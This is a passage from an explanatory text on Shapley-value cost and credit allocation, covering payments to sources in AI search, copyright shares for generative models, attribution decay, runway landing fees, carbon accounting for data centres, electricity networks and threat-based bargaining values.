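The most direct way to find a coalition's worth is to run the search again with only its documents. A second language model grades the new answer from 0 to 1, and the analyst subtracts the grade of an answer written with no documents. Six documents have 64 subsets, so one question requires 64 answers and 64 grades.

The grades are also sensitive to small changes in wording. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, an answer written from four relevant documents called the author Connie May Fowler "definitely a memoirist" and got 0.3. After they added an irrelevant fifth document, the engine wrote almost the same answer without "definitely" and got 1.0. Ten repetitions gave the same two grades. The irrelevant document therefore has a marginal contribution of 0.7 to the coalition of the four relevant documents.

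MaxShapley keeps the original answer. A language model splits it into key points, such as "Shirley Temple served as Chief of Protocol of the United States", and scores how well each document supports each point, from 0 to 1. The worth of a coalition depends on its best document for each point:

v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (highest support for point j among the documents in S)

Here wⱼ is the weight of point j. By additivity, each key point can be treated as a separate game. If three documents support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the shares are:

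| Part of the support | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Share** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

All three documents provide the first 0.3 of support, so they split it equally. Two of them provide the next 0.3 and split that equally, and the third document alone provides the remaining 0.4 and receives all of it. Economists use the same rule to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. Leave-one-out scores would be 0, 0 and 0.4, leaving most of the payment unassigned.

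MaxShapley computes exact Shapley values, but for a different game from the one defined by rerunning the search. Rerunning measures how the documents change the answer, while MaxShapley measures how well they support an existing answer. Under MaxShapley, a document can therefore receive credit for a point that the engine took from another document or could have made without any documents. Rerunning subtracts the value of what the engine can produce without documents. MaxShapley gives the empty coalition a value of zero, so the documents divide the full value of every point they support.

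How the model splits the answer into points also affects payment. If document A fully supports one of two equally weighted points and B fully supports the other, each gets half. If the model instead splits B's point into two, making three equally weighted points, B gets two-thirds.

### Agreement with human labels

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three collections: HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MS MARCO, which contains web search queries. Each question came with six documents, and two people agreed on which were relevant. The test compared the relevant documents with the same number of MaxShapley's top-ranked documents. The score was the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either.

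The average score was above 0.85, and MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by rerunning the search. On MuSiQUE, KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, used about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach a similar score. On the full MuSiQUE set of 2,417 questions, many of which require longer chains of reasoning, MaxShapley's average was lower but still above 0.70.

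MaxShapley's ranking of the documents correlated fairly strongly with the exact Shapley values on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, and moderately on MS MARCO. It's hard to say how much the disagreement should count against MaxShapley. On HotPotQA and MS MARCO it matched the human labels better than the exact values did, even though the grader used to compute the exact values was given a reference answer when one was available.

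Both tests check only which documents matter and in what order, which is not enough for a payment scheme. A method could rank all six documents correctly and still pay the best one twice as much as it should. In a smaller test, omitting the step that removes redundant key points raised the MuSiQUE score from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered the scores on the other two collections, which suggests that the key points need to be chosen carefully.

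### Sources that confirm each other

Under the best-source rule, a second document that fully supports a point adds nothing to the point's worth. It still gets paid, but out of the first document's share. A newspaper that independently confirms a rival's story therefore halves the rival's payment without increasing the total, even though the confirmation gives readers more reason to believe it.

Patel and colleagues describe an alternative in which a point with t full supporters is worth 1 + λ(t − 1), where λ is between 0 and 1. Take an answer with two equally weighted points, one supported by A and B and the other only by C. If the engine has a fixed budget per answer, the documents get these percentages:

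| Value of further support, λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best-source rule) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With a fixed budget, rewarding A and B for agreeing reduces the payment to C, the only source for its point. Whether that is fair depends on how B got its information. B made the answer more reliable if it did its own reporting, but not if it reprinted a news agency's text that A had also used. Patel and colleagues use the best-source rule because it avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates, and they suggest grouping copies before paying for corroboration. Even under the best-source rule, a publisher can gain by entering the same article twice, as in the earlier example of copied documents.

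### Which image would the model have made?

Artists usually influence an image generator's output through training rather than through a list of retrieved documents, so a coalition's worth has to be defined using a model trained only on the coalition's works.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, define that worth by the probability that such a model would produce the same image:

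v(S) = log( p_S(image) / p_∅(image) )

Here p_S is the probability under a model trained on the works of S, and p_∅ is the probability under a model trained only on public-domain material. Each copyright owner gets a share of the revenue proportional to its Shapley value, with negative values counted as zero.

The logarithm affects how much each artist is paid. Suppose artist A's works alone make an image 100 times as likely, B's alone make it twice as likely, and both together make it 200 times as likely. With the logarithm, B gets 13% of the payment. If the worth were the increase in probability itself, B would get 25%, because doubling the probability adds much more after A's works have raised it a hundredfold.

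To test the method, Wang, Deng and colleagues held back the paintings of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, trained a base model on the other artists in a public collection, and then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. The method assigned the highest share to the artist whose style the image resembled. In a similar test with text, it assigned the highest value for a medical abstract to a collection of medical abstracts, and a negative value to European Parliament proceedings.

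Wang, Deng and colleagues also trained a model on the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for a Coca-Cola logo and a DHL logo. The four brands got nearly equal shares, which the researchers see as a good result because no owner gets a disproportionate payment. But the four would split all of the owners' revenue from a logo that belongs to none of them. Converting values to percentages discards their size, so values of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same division as values of 200 and 100. The researchers acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning when only ratios count. A fixed price per unit of likelihood would avoid the problem, since owners who added almost nothing would get almost nothing.

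### Scoring everything a model produces

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) divides credit for a generator's output as a whole. A coalition's worth is a score for a large set of images, measuring, for example, their quality, diversity or aesthetic appeal. In one experiment, the players were Post-Impressionist painters and the score measured aesthetic appeal. In another, they were fashion brands and the score measured diversity.

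To score a coalition, the method runs the finished model only on prompts that belong to the coalition's members, such as those containing their names. This avoids training a new model for each coalition. The method scores a sample of coalitions, fits a tree-based model to the scores, and computes that model's exact Shapley values. Lu and colleagues report that it predicts the behaviour of models trained on other subsets better than earlier methods do.

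The shortcut assumes that images made for one artist's prompts would hardly change if another artist's works had been left out of training. If a model learned brushwork from Gauguin and uses it when prompted for a Van Gogh, removing Gauguin's prompts leaves that influence in place, and Gauguin gets no credit for it.

The choice of score matters even more. If the score is an average, an artist whose images score 4 lowers the worth of a coalition whose images average 6, and can end up with a negative share. A negative share may help a company choose training data for attractive pictures, but it would be a poor reason to refuse payment to an artist whose deliberately ugly pictures customers keep requesting.

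### Developers and prompters as players

Artists aren't the only people who contribute to an image. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest making the AI developer a player as well, with every coalition worth zero unless it includes the developer. The developer's share then depends on how the artists' works combine. With nine artists, three simple cases give:

| What the artists' works add | Developer | Each artist |
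|---|---|---|
| Each adds the same amount, whatever the others add | 50% | 5.6% |
| Any one artist's works are enough | 90% | 1.1% |
| All nine artists' works are necessary | 10% | 10% |

The developer does best when the artists are interchangeable, since it can then do without any one of them.

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also includes the makers of base models and the people who fine-tune models, combine them, or write prompts. A coalition's worth is the average similarity between the images it could produce and the finished image, measured by CLIP, a model that represents images by their content and style.

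A prompt with no model can't produce an image, so the designers had to choose a worth for each incomplete coalition. In the training stage, they gave a base model alone a worth of zero, a rule that nobody could check by experiment. For a coalition with training images and someone to fine-tune a model on them, but no base model, they used the similarity score of images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a publicly available generator. The base model's maker is therefore paid only for improving on that substitute.

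In one test, someone had combined three models into a new one, for a face, a claymation style and an ancient style. The resulting image showed almost no trace of claymation. A hundred volunteers judged how much each part had contributed:

| Contributor | Shapley value | AME | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Claymation model | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Ancient-style model | 23.4% | 25.1% | 27% |
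| Work of combining them | 63.1% | 64.3% | 62% |

The claymation model gets 5% under the plain Shapley value because CLIP gives even unrelated images a positive similarity, while an empty coalition scores zero. AME corrects this with a penalty. If a player on its own is worth less than 0.5, its contributions to small coalitions count for about a hundredth as much. Shi and colleagues chose the threshold and the size of the penalty to fit human ratings, so the close match for claymation is weak evidence that the method would work on other images. The penalised shares are no longer Shapley values, because the weights depend on the player as well as the size of the coalition. Subtracting the similarity of an unrelated image from every score might have been a simpler solution.

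### Attribution decay

All these schemes require an artist's work to make a measurable difference to the generated output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise. They found that the difference shrinks as the training set grows, an effect they call *attribution decay*.

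Testing this by retraining would require one new model for each artist. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator from many smaller models and averaged their predictions. They trained a different set of these models on each artist's works, with the same number of models in every set. To remove an artist, they switched off every model trained on that artist's works. Because the sets were all different but equal in size, at least one model trained on each other artist's works remained active. Twelve models, with six for each artist, would provide 924 different sets, enough for the 744 artists in one of their examples.

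They then regenerated the image from the same random noise and, where there was one, the same prompt. They repeated this for every artist and recorded the largest change from any single removal. Across 24 generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, this largest change fell as the training set grew. This held whether they removed single images, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. It also held when they removed a fixed proportion of the data, and when they trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch as a small-scale check.

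In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images did not change by a single pixel, whichever training image researchers removed. Matching an output to the most similar training image also became less reliable with more data. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image similar to a landscape by Thomas Jones, and it produced nearly the same image after researchers removed all of Jones's works from the training data.

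Dai and Gifford conclude that such images can't be attributed to any individual artist. This is a serious problem for leave-one-out payments, because everyone's score approaches zero. In Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), Dai notes the irony that, for anyone who considers training on people's work infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

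Shapley shares can stay positive even when leave-one-out scores fall to zero, as in the earlier example of two players who could each do a whole job alone. Dai and Gifford suspect that the decay occurs because a model learns the same things from many works in a large collection. In an extreme case, suppose any 100 of the 744 artists would be enough to produce an image. Every leave-one-out score is then zero, but each artist's Shapley share is 1/744, or 0.13%. If the developer is also a player, it gets 87% and each artist gets 0.018%.

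Attribution decay weakens the case for paying each artist for a distinct contribution to each image, because Shapley shares become nearly equal when artists are nearly interchangeable. Any remaining differences come from small coalitions, which are hypothetical models trained on only a few artists' works, and no company would release such models. But attribution decay doesn't show that artists as a group contributed nothing, so it is a poor argument for paying them nothing.

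The finding has limits. Commercial generators learn from up to about a billion images, far more than any in the study, and they still occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models show the same decay. The finding also covers only the removal of one artist at a time. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners who each hold a large part of the data, and their experiments had four or five. A record company or picture agency might therefore get a meaningful share even if none of its artists would alone.

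### Fees and royalties

Even when removing a large catalogue has a real effect, payment based on that effect requires measuring it accurately. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. They compared the measured effects with estimates from two methods that need less computation, neither of which uses Shapley values. The two methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A constant difference in scale would not change percentage shares, but for several artists only one of the methods estimated a positive contribution.

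Zhang and colleagues derive a royalty rate that balances paying artists for their contributions against exposing them to random changes in income. In the simplest case it is

royalty rate = (1/α) × SNR / (1 + SNR)

where α measures how much the artist dislikes risk, and SNR is the variance of the artist's true contribution divided by the variance of the measurement error. The median SNR was about 0.05. With α = 2, the formula gives a royalty rate of 2.4% of the revenue attributed to the artist, with a fixed fee making up the rest of the payment. An SNR of 1 would raise the rate to 25%. At most one of the 22 catalogues had an accurate enough measurement for royalties to do better than a fixed fee.

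The formula assumes that the designer values a close link between pay and contribution. In the same model, a platform that cares only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, no matter how accurate the measurements are, because it would have to compensate artists for the risk that royalties create.

Most existing payment schemes do not measure each source's contribution. Zhang and colleagues report that where training data is licensed, the parties negotiate flat fees for whole catalogues or genres. For search, Patel and colleagues cite Gist and O'Reilly Answers, which promise to compensate content providers, and Cloudflare's *pay per crawl*, which lets websites charge AI crawlers for access. The charge applies whether or not the page later contributes to an answer.

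Patel and colleagues describe the compensation rules as opaque and find no clear evidence that payments depend on a source's relevance to the answer. They name no operating scheme that uses Shapley shares. They suggest starting in fields with few providers, such as academic publishing or news, where a search company could divide part of its subscription or advertising income among publishers according to their MaxShapley scores. It could instead use each publisher's score as the probability of showing that publisher's advertisements beside the answer.

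## Cost functions for shared facilities

The users of a dam, a runway or a data centre must divide its cost, as the three towns did. To compute their shares, someone must first estimate the cost of serving each possible group of users, and nearly all of these estimates are for facilities that nobody will build.

### Filling in the table

*Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) uses the same least-cost definition of c(S) as the water study. An engineer might estimate the cost of one joint facility for each coalition, then check whether the coalition would save money by splitting into smaller groups, and enter the cost of the cheapest arrangement. This check makes the cost function *subadditive*, meaning that separate groups never cost more together than apart. Without it, the table could include joint plants that no one would choose, like the 9.0 million plant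 for towns A and C.

The check assumes that forming a group costs nothing, but Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, warns that it can be expensive. If two towns need a new water authority, their legal fees might exceed what they save on pipes, and the analyst has to decide whether to include those fees in the table.

With five users, the cost function has 31 entries, and only one describes the facility they will actually share. Shubik expects analysts to rule out many combinations quickly, but the Shapley formula still needs a number for each one. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, accepts that users often can't leave and build their own facility, but argues that the cost of doing so is still a meaningful reference point for judging what they pay. That is reasonable if engineers can estimate the cost. In the preface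 to *Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) recommends a chapter on Japan's Sameura Dam as a "sobering antidote" to theory that takes such data for granted, because the real calculation needed many ad hoc assumptions.

A stand-alone facility may also cost more than it is worth to its user. If a dam for river traffic alone would cost 50 million dollars and bring benefits of 20 million, nobody would build it, so 50 million is a poor measure of what river traffic saves by sharing. Water engineers usually correct for this by capping the stand-alone cost at the benefit, as Tijs and Driessen describe.

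### The Tennessee Valley dams

In 1933, the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to develop the Tennessee River. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the founding act required the TVA to decide how much of the cost of Norris Dam and the Muscle Shoals project to charge to flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and hydroelectric power. As a cooperative game, the players were these purposes, and a coalition's cost was the cost of a river system built to serve only the purposes in it. Charging more of the cost to navigation and flood control made the TVA's electricity appear less expensive.

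The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) charged the whole cost of its power-only plants to power. For dams with several purposes, it investigated many methods and issued seven allocation reports, the last covering 16 projects. Its engineers and economists did this work in the 1930s, before the Shapley value existed. Some of their methods charged each purpose its leave-one-out cost and then divided the remainder. The Federal Power Commission reviewed the results in 1949.

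### Three aircraft and one runway

A runway has an unusually simple cost function. Suppose three aircraft need runways costing 3, 6 and 10 million dollars. A runway long enough for the largest also serves the other two at no extra cost, so the cost of any coalition is the cost of its most demanding member:

c(S) = the highest individual cost in S

The small and medium aircraft together cost 6 million, and any coalition that includes the large one costs 10 million. An obvious way to divide the 10 million is to cut the runway into three stretches and split the cost of each stretch equally among the aircraft that need it:

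| Stretch | Cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Share** | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

MaxShapley applies this arithmetic to documents supporting the same key point. The airport economists Baker and Thompson had proposed it for landing charges by 1971, apparently because it seemed sensible. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that it gives exactly the Shapley value.

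To prove this, we can treat each stretch as a separate game. In the game for the second stretch, a coalition costs 3 million if it contains the medium or the large aircraft, and nothing otherwise. The small aircraft never adds to the cost, so it pays nothing by the null-player axiom. The medium and large aircraft are interchangeable, so they pay equal amounts by symmetry. Those amounts sum to 3 million by efficiency, so each pays 1.5 million. The same reasoning applies to the other stretches. The cost of a coalition's runway is the sum of the costs of the stretches it needs, so the three games add up to the original one, and by additivity each aircraft's Shapley value is the sum of its payments.

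Averaging over all joining orders gives the same result. The first aircraft to arrive that needs a given stretch of runway pays its full cost, and later arrivals use it for free. If k aircraft need the stretch, each is equally likely to be the first of them to arrive, so each pays 1/k of the cost on average.

For n users in order of increasing cost, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, user i pays

c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

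Calculating the charges under this rule takes a few divisions, whereas the general Shapley formula would need the costs of all 2ⁿ coalitions. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, a 1982 paper by Pradeep Dubey, shows without relying on artificial games far removed from airports that this rule is the only one that meets a list of natural requirements for dividing runway costs.

Thomson's survey gives other rules for the same cost function. If each aircraft pays only for the runway it needs beyond what smaller aircraft need, the bills are 3, 3 and 4 million. If all three save the same amount compared with building alone, the bills are 0, 3 and 7 million. No group pays more than its stand-alone cost under either rule or the Shapley value, so the small aircraft could pay anything from nothing to 3 million without a reason to leave.

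Thomson also notes that the equal split is standard for irrigation ditches, where each rancher needs the ditch only as far as the ranch. Two ranchers at the same distance have equal Shapley shares even if they water very different areas of land, because the cost function includes how far the ditch must run for each of them but not what they gain from it.

### Landing charges at Birmingham

An airport charges for landings, so the players could be individual landings instead of types of aircraft. Suppose the runway serves 100 small landings, 10 medium ones and 1 large one over its life. The Shapley value splits the cost of the first stretch equally among all 111 landings and the cost of the second among the 11 medium and large ones, and it assigns the full cost of the third to the large landing.

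| | Each landing pays | All landings of this type pay |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.027 | 2.70 |
| Medium | 0.300 | 3.00 |
| Large | 4.300 | 4.30 |

The small aircraft now pay a total of 2.70 million instead of 1 million, although the runway and its cost are unchanged. If there were two or more large landings, cancelling any one landing would not shorten the runway, so every landing would have a leave-one-out cost of zero. An airport that charged each landing only its leave-one-out cost would recover nothing.

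Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, used the model to assess investment and pricing at Birmingham Airport in England in 1968–69. The data cover 11 types of aircraft making 6,876 landings and as many take-offs, and now come with the software package described in AirportProblems' *Birmingham Airport data* (2025). For each type, they include the number of movements, the average fee, and the assumed capital cost used in the runway game. They list maintenance separately as a cost per movement, which the package's example adds to each movement's share of the capital cost.

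Littlechild and Thompson set aside congestion, which they considered negligible at most airports of the time. At a crowded airport, their cost function would leave out important delays, since an extra small aircraft at the busiest hour holds up everyone behind it even though it needs no more runway.

### Peak demand or total use

Many shared facilities must be large enough to meet peak demand. Suppose two daytime users and one night user of a data centre each need 10 units of capacity, and a unit costs 1. Demand is 20 units by day and 10 by night, so the centre needs 20 units.

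If two daytime users and one night user share a facility, and a coalition's cost is its peak demand, each user alone costs 10 and the two daytime users together cost 20. A daytime user and the night user together cost only 10, because they can use the same machines at different times. The night user therefore adds 10 when it joins first and nothing otherwise. It joins first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley share is 3.33. The total cost for all three is 20, so the daytime users pay 8.33 each.

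If the cost is instead proportional to total use, each user adds the same amount to every coalition and pays 6.67, twice the night user's bill under the peak version. The choice between the two cost functions depends on what causes the expense. An equal split is justified if the machines wear out with use, but the peak version fits better if they become obsolete after a few years regardless of use.

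Leave-one-out charges would be 10 for each daytime user and nothing for the night user, because the service would need just as many machines without the night user. In this example, these charges recover the full cost of 20. They also avoid an awkward feature of the Shapley shares, which make one daytime user and the night user together pay 11.67 for a service they could provide themselves for 10.

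The Shapley charge can also discourage harmless use. If the night job is worth only 3 to its owner, the owner will not run it at a charge of 3.33. The machines then stand idle at night, and the daytime users pay 10 each instead of 8.33. A night charge of 3 would leave everyone at least as well off as they are without the night job.

In a chapter of Young's 1985 volume, Ted Groves considers a firm whose divisions share a service such as computing, and whose managers don't know how much of it each division needs. He proves that no method of charging the divisions can both recover the full cost exactly and lead them to report their true demands so that the firm provides the best level of service.

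### The carbon cost of a data centre

*Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) applies the peak-demand cost function to carbon emissions, dividing a data centre's emissions among its *workloads*, the separate computing jobs that customers run. The emissions include *operational carbon*, which comes from the electricity, and *embodied carbon*, which comes from making the hardware and buildings. Embodied carbon accounts for about half of the emissions at companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

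Existing tools divide embodied carbon in several ways, if at all. Some base the split on the customer's bill or energy consumption, which can be badly misleading. In the server that Han and colleagues studied, the memory drew 25 watts and its manufacture emitted 147 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the processors drew 165 watts and their manufacture emitted 10 kilograms. They mainly compare their method with the Green Software Foundation's standard, which assigns carbon to each workload according to how much hardware it reserves and for how long, at the same rate regardless of the time of day.

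Fair-CO2 treats Shapley shares of peak demand, with workloads as the players, as the correct answer. Computing these shares exactly is infeasible for the roughly two million virtual machines in its data, a 2017 record from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so it makes time periods the players instead. The worth of a set of periods is the highest demand in any of them, which makes the problem a runway game.

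In the example with three users, night needs a "runway" of 10 and day one of 20. They share the first 10 equally and day pays for the rest, so night's Shapley value is 5 and day's is 15. Fair-CO2 uses these values to set the rates, so a unit of use costs three times as much by day as by night. The rates that recover the full 20 are 0.857 by day and 0.286 by night. The different methods give these bills:

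| Method | Each daytime user | Night user |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate at all times | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Rate proportional to current demand | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Shapley value, users as players | 8.33 | 3.33 |
| Fair-CO2, periods as players | 8.57 | 2.86 |
| Leave-one-out | 10.00 | 0 |

Han and colleagues split the 30 days of Azure data into ten periods, then kept splitting those periods until each lasted five minutes. The calculation took 27 seconds on one core of a desktop processor.

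The test of the approximation used 10,000 random schedules with at most 22 workloads each, few enough to compute the exact Shapley shares. Charging the same rate at all times missed the exact shares by about 80% on average, charging in proportion to current demand by 31%, and Fair-CO2 by 19%. For the worst-treated workload in each schedule, the average errors were 279%, 90% and 55%.

Han and colleagues describe these results as differences in fairness, but they define fairness as closeness to the Shapley shares of peak demand. The test shows that Fair-CO2 approximates those shares better than the alternatives do, but it does not justify using peak demand as the cost function to someone who thinks customers should pay for what they use.

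The charge for a long-running workload depends heavily on the method used to divide the cost. Suppose one user needs 10 units by day and another needs 10 units day and night. Each adds 10 to the peak of any coalition, so the exact Shapley shares are 10 and 10, although the second user occupies the machines for twice as long. Fair-CO2 would charge them 8.57 and 11.43, and a constant rate would charge 6.67 and 13.33. Han and colleagues regard the extra charge for long-running workloads as an error and suggest a discount, but many customers would probably think the extra charge is too small.

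The peak principle also applies only within each month. In their example, Han and colleagues spread a server's embodied carbon evenly over its lifetime, then divide each month's portion according to demand. A quiet month is assigned as much carbon as a busy one, so a unit of computing is assigned more carbon in the quiet month, even though within a month it is assigned less at night than during the day.

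A second part of Fair-CO2 deals with workloads that slow each other down when they share a server. When Han and colleagues ran two test programs together, one took 87% longer than it did alone and the other 39% longer. If workloads are charged for time used, the program that is slowed more is also charged more. Fair-CO2 instead weights each workload by how much, on average, it has slowed others and been slowed by them in the past. In 10,000 simulated groups of workloads, this reduced the average error from 9.7% to 1.7%, again measured against exact Shapley shares.

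Han and colleagues also propose publishing the rates live, so that customers can adjust. In a simulated week, a document-search program that changed its settings as the rates changed was responsible for 38.4% less carbon than the same program at its fastest settings. Part of that reduction is in embodied carbon, which manufacturers emitted before the week began, so that part lowers actual emissions only if lower peaks lead the company to buy fewer servers.

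Later work considers who may use the machines, as well as how to divide their emissions. *CarbonShare* (Thiede, Irwin and Shenoy, 2026) compares policies for sharing a computing cluster fairly in terms of carbon. On a large industrial workload, its most flexible "footprint-fair" policy performed up to 30% better than a stricter "rate-fair" one.

### Electricity networks

Researchers have also proposed Shapley shares for electricity. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) lists applications to shared batteries, network charges and *virtual power plants*, which are groups of small generators that operate as one.

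*Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities* (2025) considers neighbourhoods that schedule their electricity use jointly. Their total cost is the lowest operating cost that an optimisation program can find for the whole group. Dividing this cost by the energy each neighbourhood uses at its point on the network gives no credit to one that saves the others money by shifting its own demand. The paper proposes dividing the savings by Shapley value and subtracting each neighbourhood's share from what it would have paid alone.

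*Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) uses a quite different cost function, the cost of *imbalances*, which are the gaps between consumers' expected and actual electricity use. Opposite errors cancel, so a group can owe much less than its members would separately. Suppose A and C each use 10 units more than expected, B uses 10 less than expected, and each unit of net imbalance costs 1 in either direction. They would owe 30 separately but 10 together.

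| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own imbalance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 6.67 | −3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

B's error was as large as the others', but B gets money back because its error offsets one of theirs. If C had also used too little, A would be the one receiving a payment. The bill so depends on luck as well as behaviour, at least over a single period. As in the peak-demand example, the Shapley shares leave some groups worse off than they would be alone. A and B would owe nothing as a pair, but with C included they pay 3.33 between them. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* compares the Shapley value with leave-one-out charges, which are much quicker to compute.

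Dividing power stations' carbon emissions among users raises the same problem on a larger scale, since the analyst must work out what the system would emit if it served only some of them. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) reports a method that estimates Shapley shares for thousands of users within five minutes, the interval at which operators update the system. Earlier Shapley calculations of this kind covered only dozens. The paper uses the results to benchmark existing rules, such as tracing emissions along the flow of power or charging each user for the emissions of one extra unit of demand.

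## When a group's worth depends on what the others do

Serving towns A and B costs 10.3 million dollars whatever town C does about its own water. The worth of many other groups depends on what outsiders do. A firm's profit, for example, depends on how much its rivals produce, and an AI agent's work can be useless if another agent ignores it. A characteristic function assigns only one value to each coalition, so whoever defines it must assume something about how the outsiders behave.

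Suppose two players can earn 10 by working together. If they don't cooperate, player 1 can either produce, which earns each of them 4, or sabotage player 2, which leaves player 1 with 3 and player 2 with nothing. Player 2 has no decision to make. The pair is worth 10, but player 2 alone could be worth 4 or 0, depending on what player 1 does.

### Guarantees, self-interest and threats

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a coalition's worth as the total it can guarantee its members, however the outsiders act. Player 1 can guarantee 4 by producing, and player 2 can guarantee nothing. With two players, the Shapley value gives each player their worth alone plus half of what cooperation adds. Cooperation adds 6 here, so the shares are 7 and 3.

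Alternatively, the analyst could assume ordinary self-interest. Player 1 would then produce, because 4 is more than 3. Each player is worth 4 alone and cooperation adds 2, so each player's share is 5.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain why game theorists have long had doubts about guaranteed worth. It gives player 1 a worth of 4, which requires player 1 to produce, and player 2 a worth of 0, which requires player 1 to commit sabotage, but player 1 can't do both. It also ignores how much a player would lose by carrying out a threat. The shares would be 7 and 3 whether sabotage left player 1 with 3, nothing or a heavy loss. Shapley pointed out this second problem in 1953.

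John Harsanyi proposed a remedy in 1963, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose the players would get a and b if their talks failed, and an agreement splits the gain from cooperating equally. Player 1 then gets

a + (10 − a − b)/2 = 5 + (a − b)/2

so only the difference between a and b matters. Producing gives a difference of 0 and sabotage gives 3, so player 1 threatens sabotage and the shares are 6.5 and 3.5. If sabotage left player 1 with only 1, the difference would be 1 and the shares 5.5 and 4.5. If it cost player 1 more than it cost player 2, the threat would be useless and the shares would be 5 and 5.

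Harsanyi's procedure for more than two players was complicated, and Kohlberg and Neyman replace it with a short formula. Imagine that the members of a coalition S act as one player and everybody else acts as another. The *threat power* of S, written δ(S), is the largest lead that S can guarantee, where the lead is the total payoff of S minus the total payoff of the outsiders. For the grand coalition, it is simply the highest total available. The value of player i is

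γᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ) / n

where δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of the k-player coalitions that include i. For player 1 this is (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5.

The result is still a Shapley value. It is the one for the characteristic function v(S) = (δ(N) + δ(S))/2, where N is the grand coalition. The three definitions therefore differ only in the table they supply:

| Definition of worth | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Shapley shares |
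|---|---|---|---|
| What a player can guarantee | 4 | 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Ordinary self-interest | 4 | 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Best achievable difference | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |

Kohlberg and Neyman also prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Four are efficiency, symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity, stated for the original situation with its actions and payoffs. The fifth, *balanced threats*, requires that every player get zero if every coalition has a threat power of zero. This theorem covers the step from the situation to the table, which Shapley's original theorem leaves out. But they also show that replacing balanced threats with a similar axiom about guarantees singles out the 7 and 3 division. People who disagree about how to define worth can therefore disagree in the same way about which of the two axioms to adopt.

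### Paying people not to do harm

One of Kohlberg and Neyman's applications is bribery. An official can approve or block a large number of projects, all at once, and each is worth 1 to its owner. The official gains nothing directly either way. Under guaranteed worth, the official gets half the total, like the factory owner whose ten workers could produce nothing alone. Under the threat-based definition, the official gets about a quarter, because blocking the projects would also hurt any owners who had sided with the official. Two officials get about 42% between them if both must approve, and about 8% if either one's approval is enough.

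Kohlberg and Neyman suggest that these figures could help a government decide how severely to punish bribery. The same formula looks much worse as a rule for dividing money fairly. *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of Alignment Forum posts by Diffractor, connects the Shapley value, Nash's bargaining solution and the two-player version of the threat-based value, known as the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. Diffractor warns that anyone who expects such a division has a reason to invent new ways of hurting the others. A player who finds a costless way to do $1,000 of damage can demand $500 for not using it. In the running example, suppose player 1 acquires a weapon that, if used, would leave player 1 with 4 and player 2 with −2. Player 1's share rises from 6.5 to 8, even though player 1 never uses the weapon.

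Diffractor blames the assumption that having more options never lowers a player's value. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Adding a steering wheel would give the first driver more options but weaken their position.

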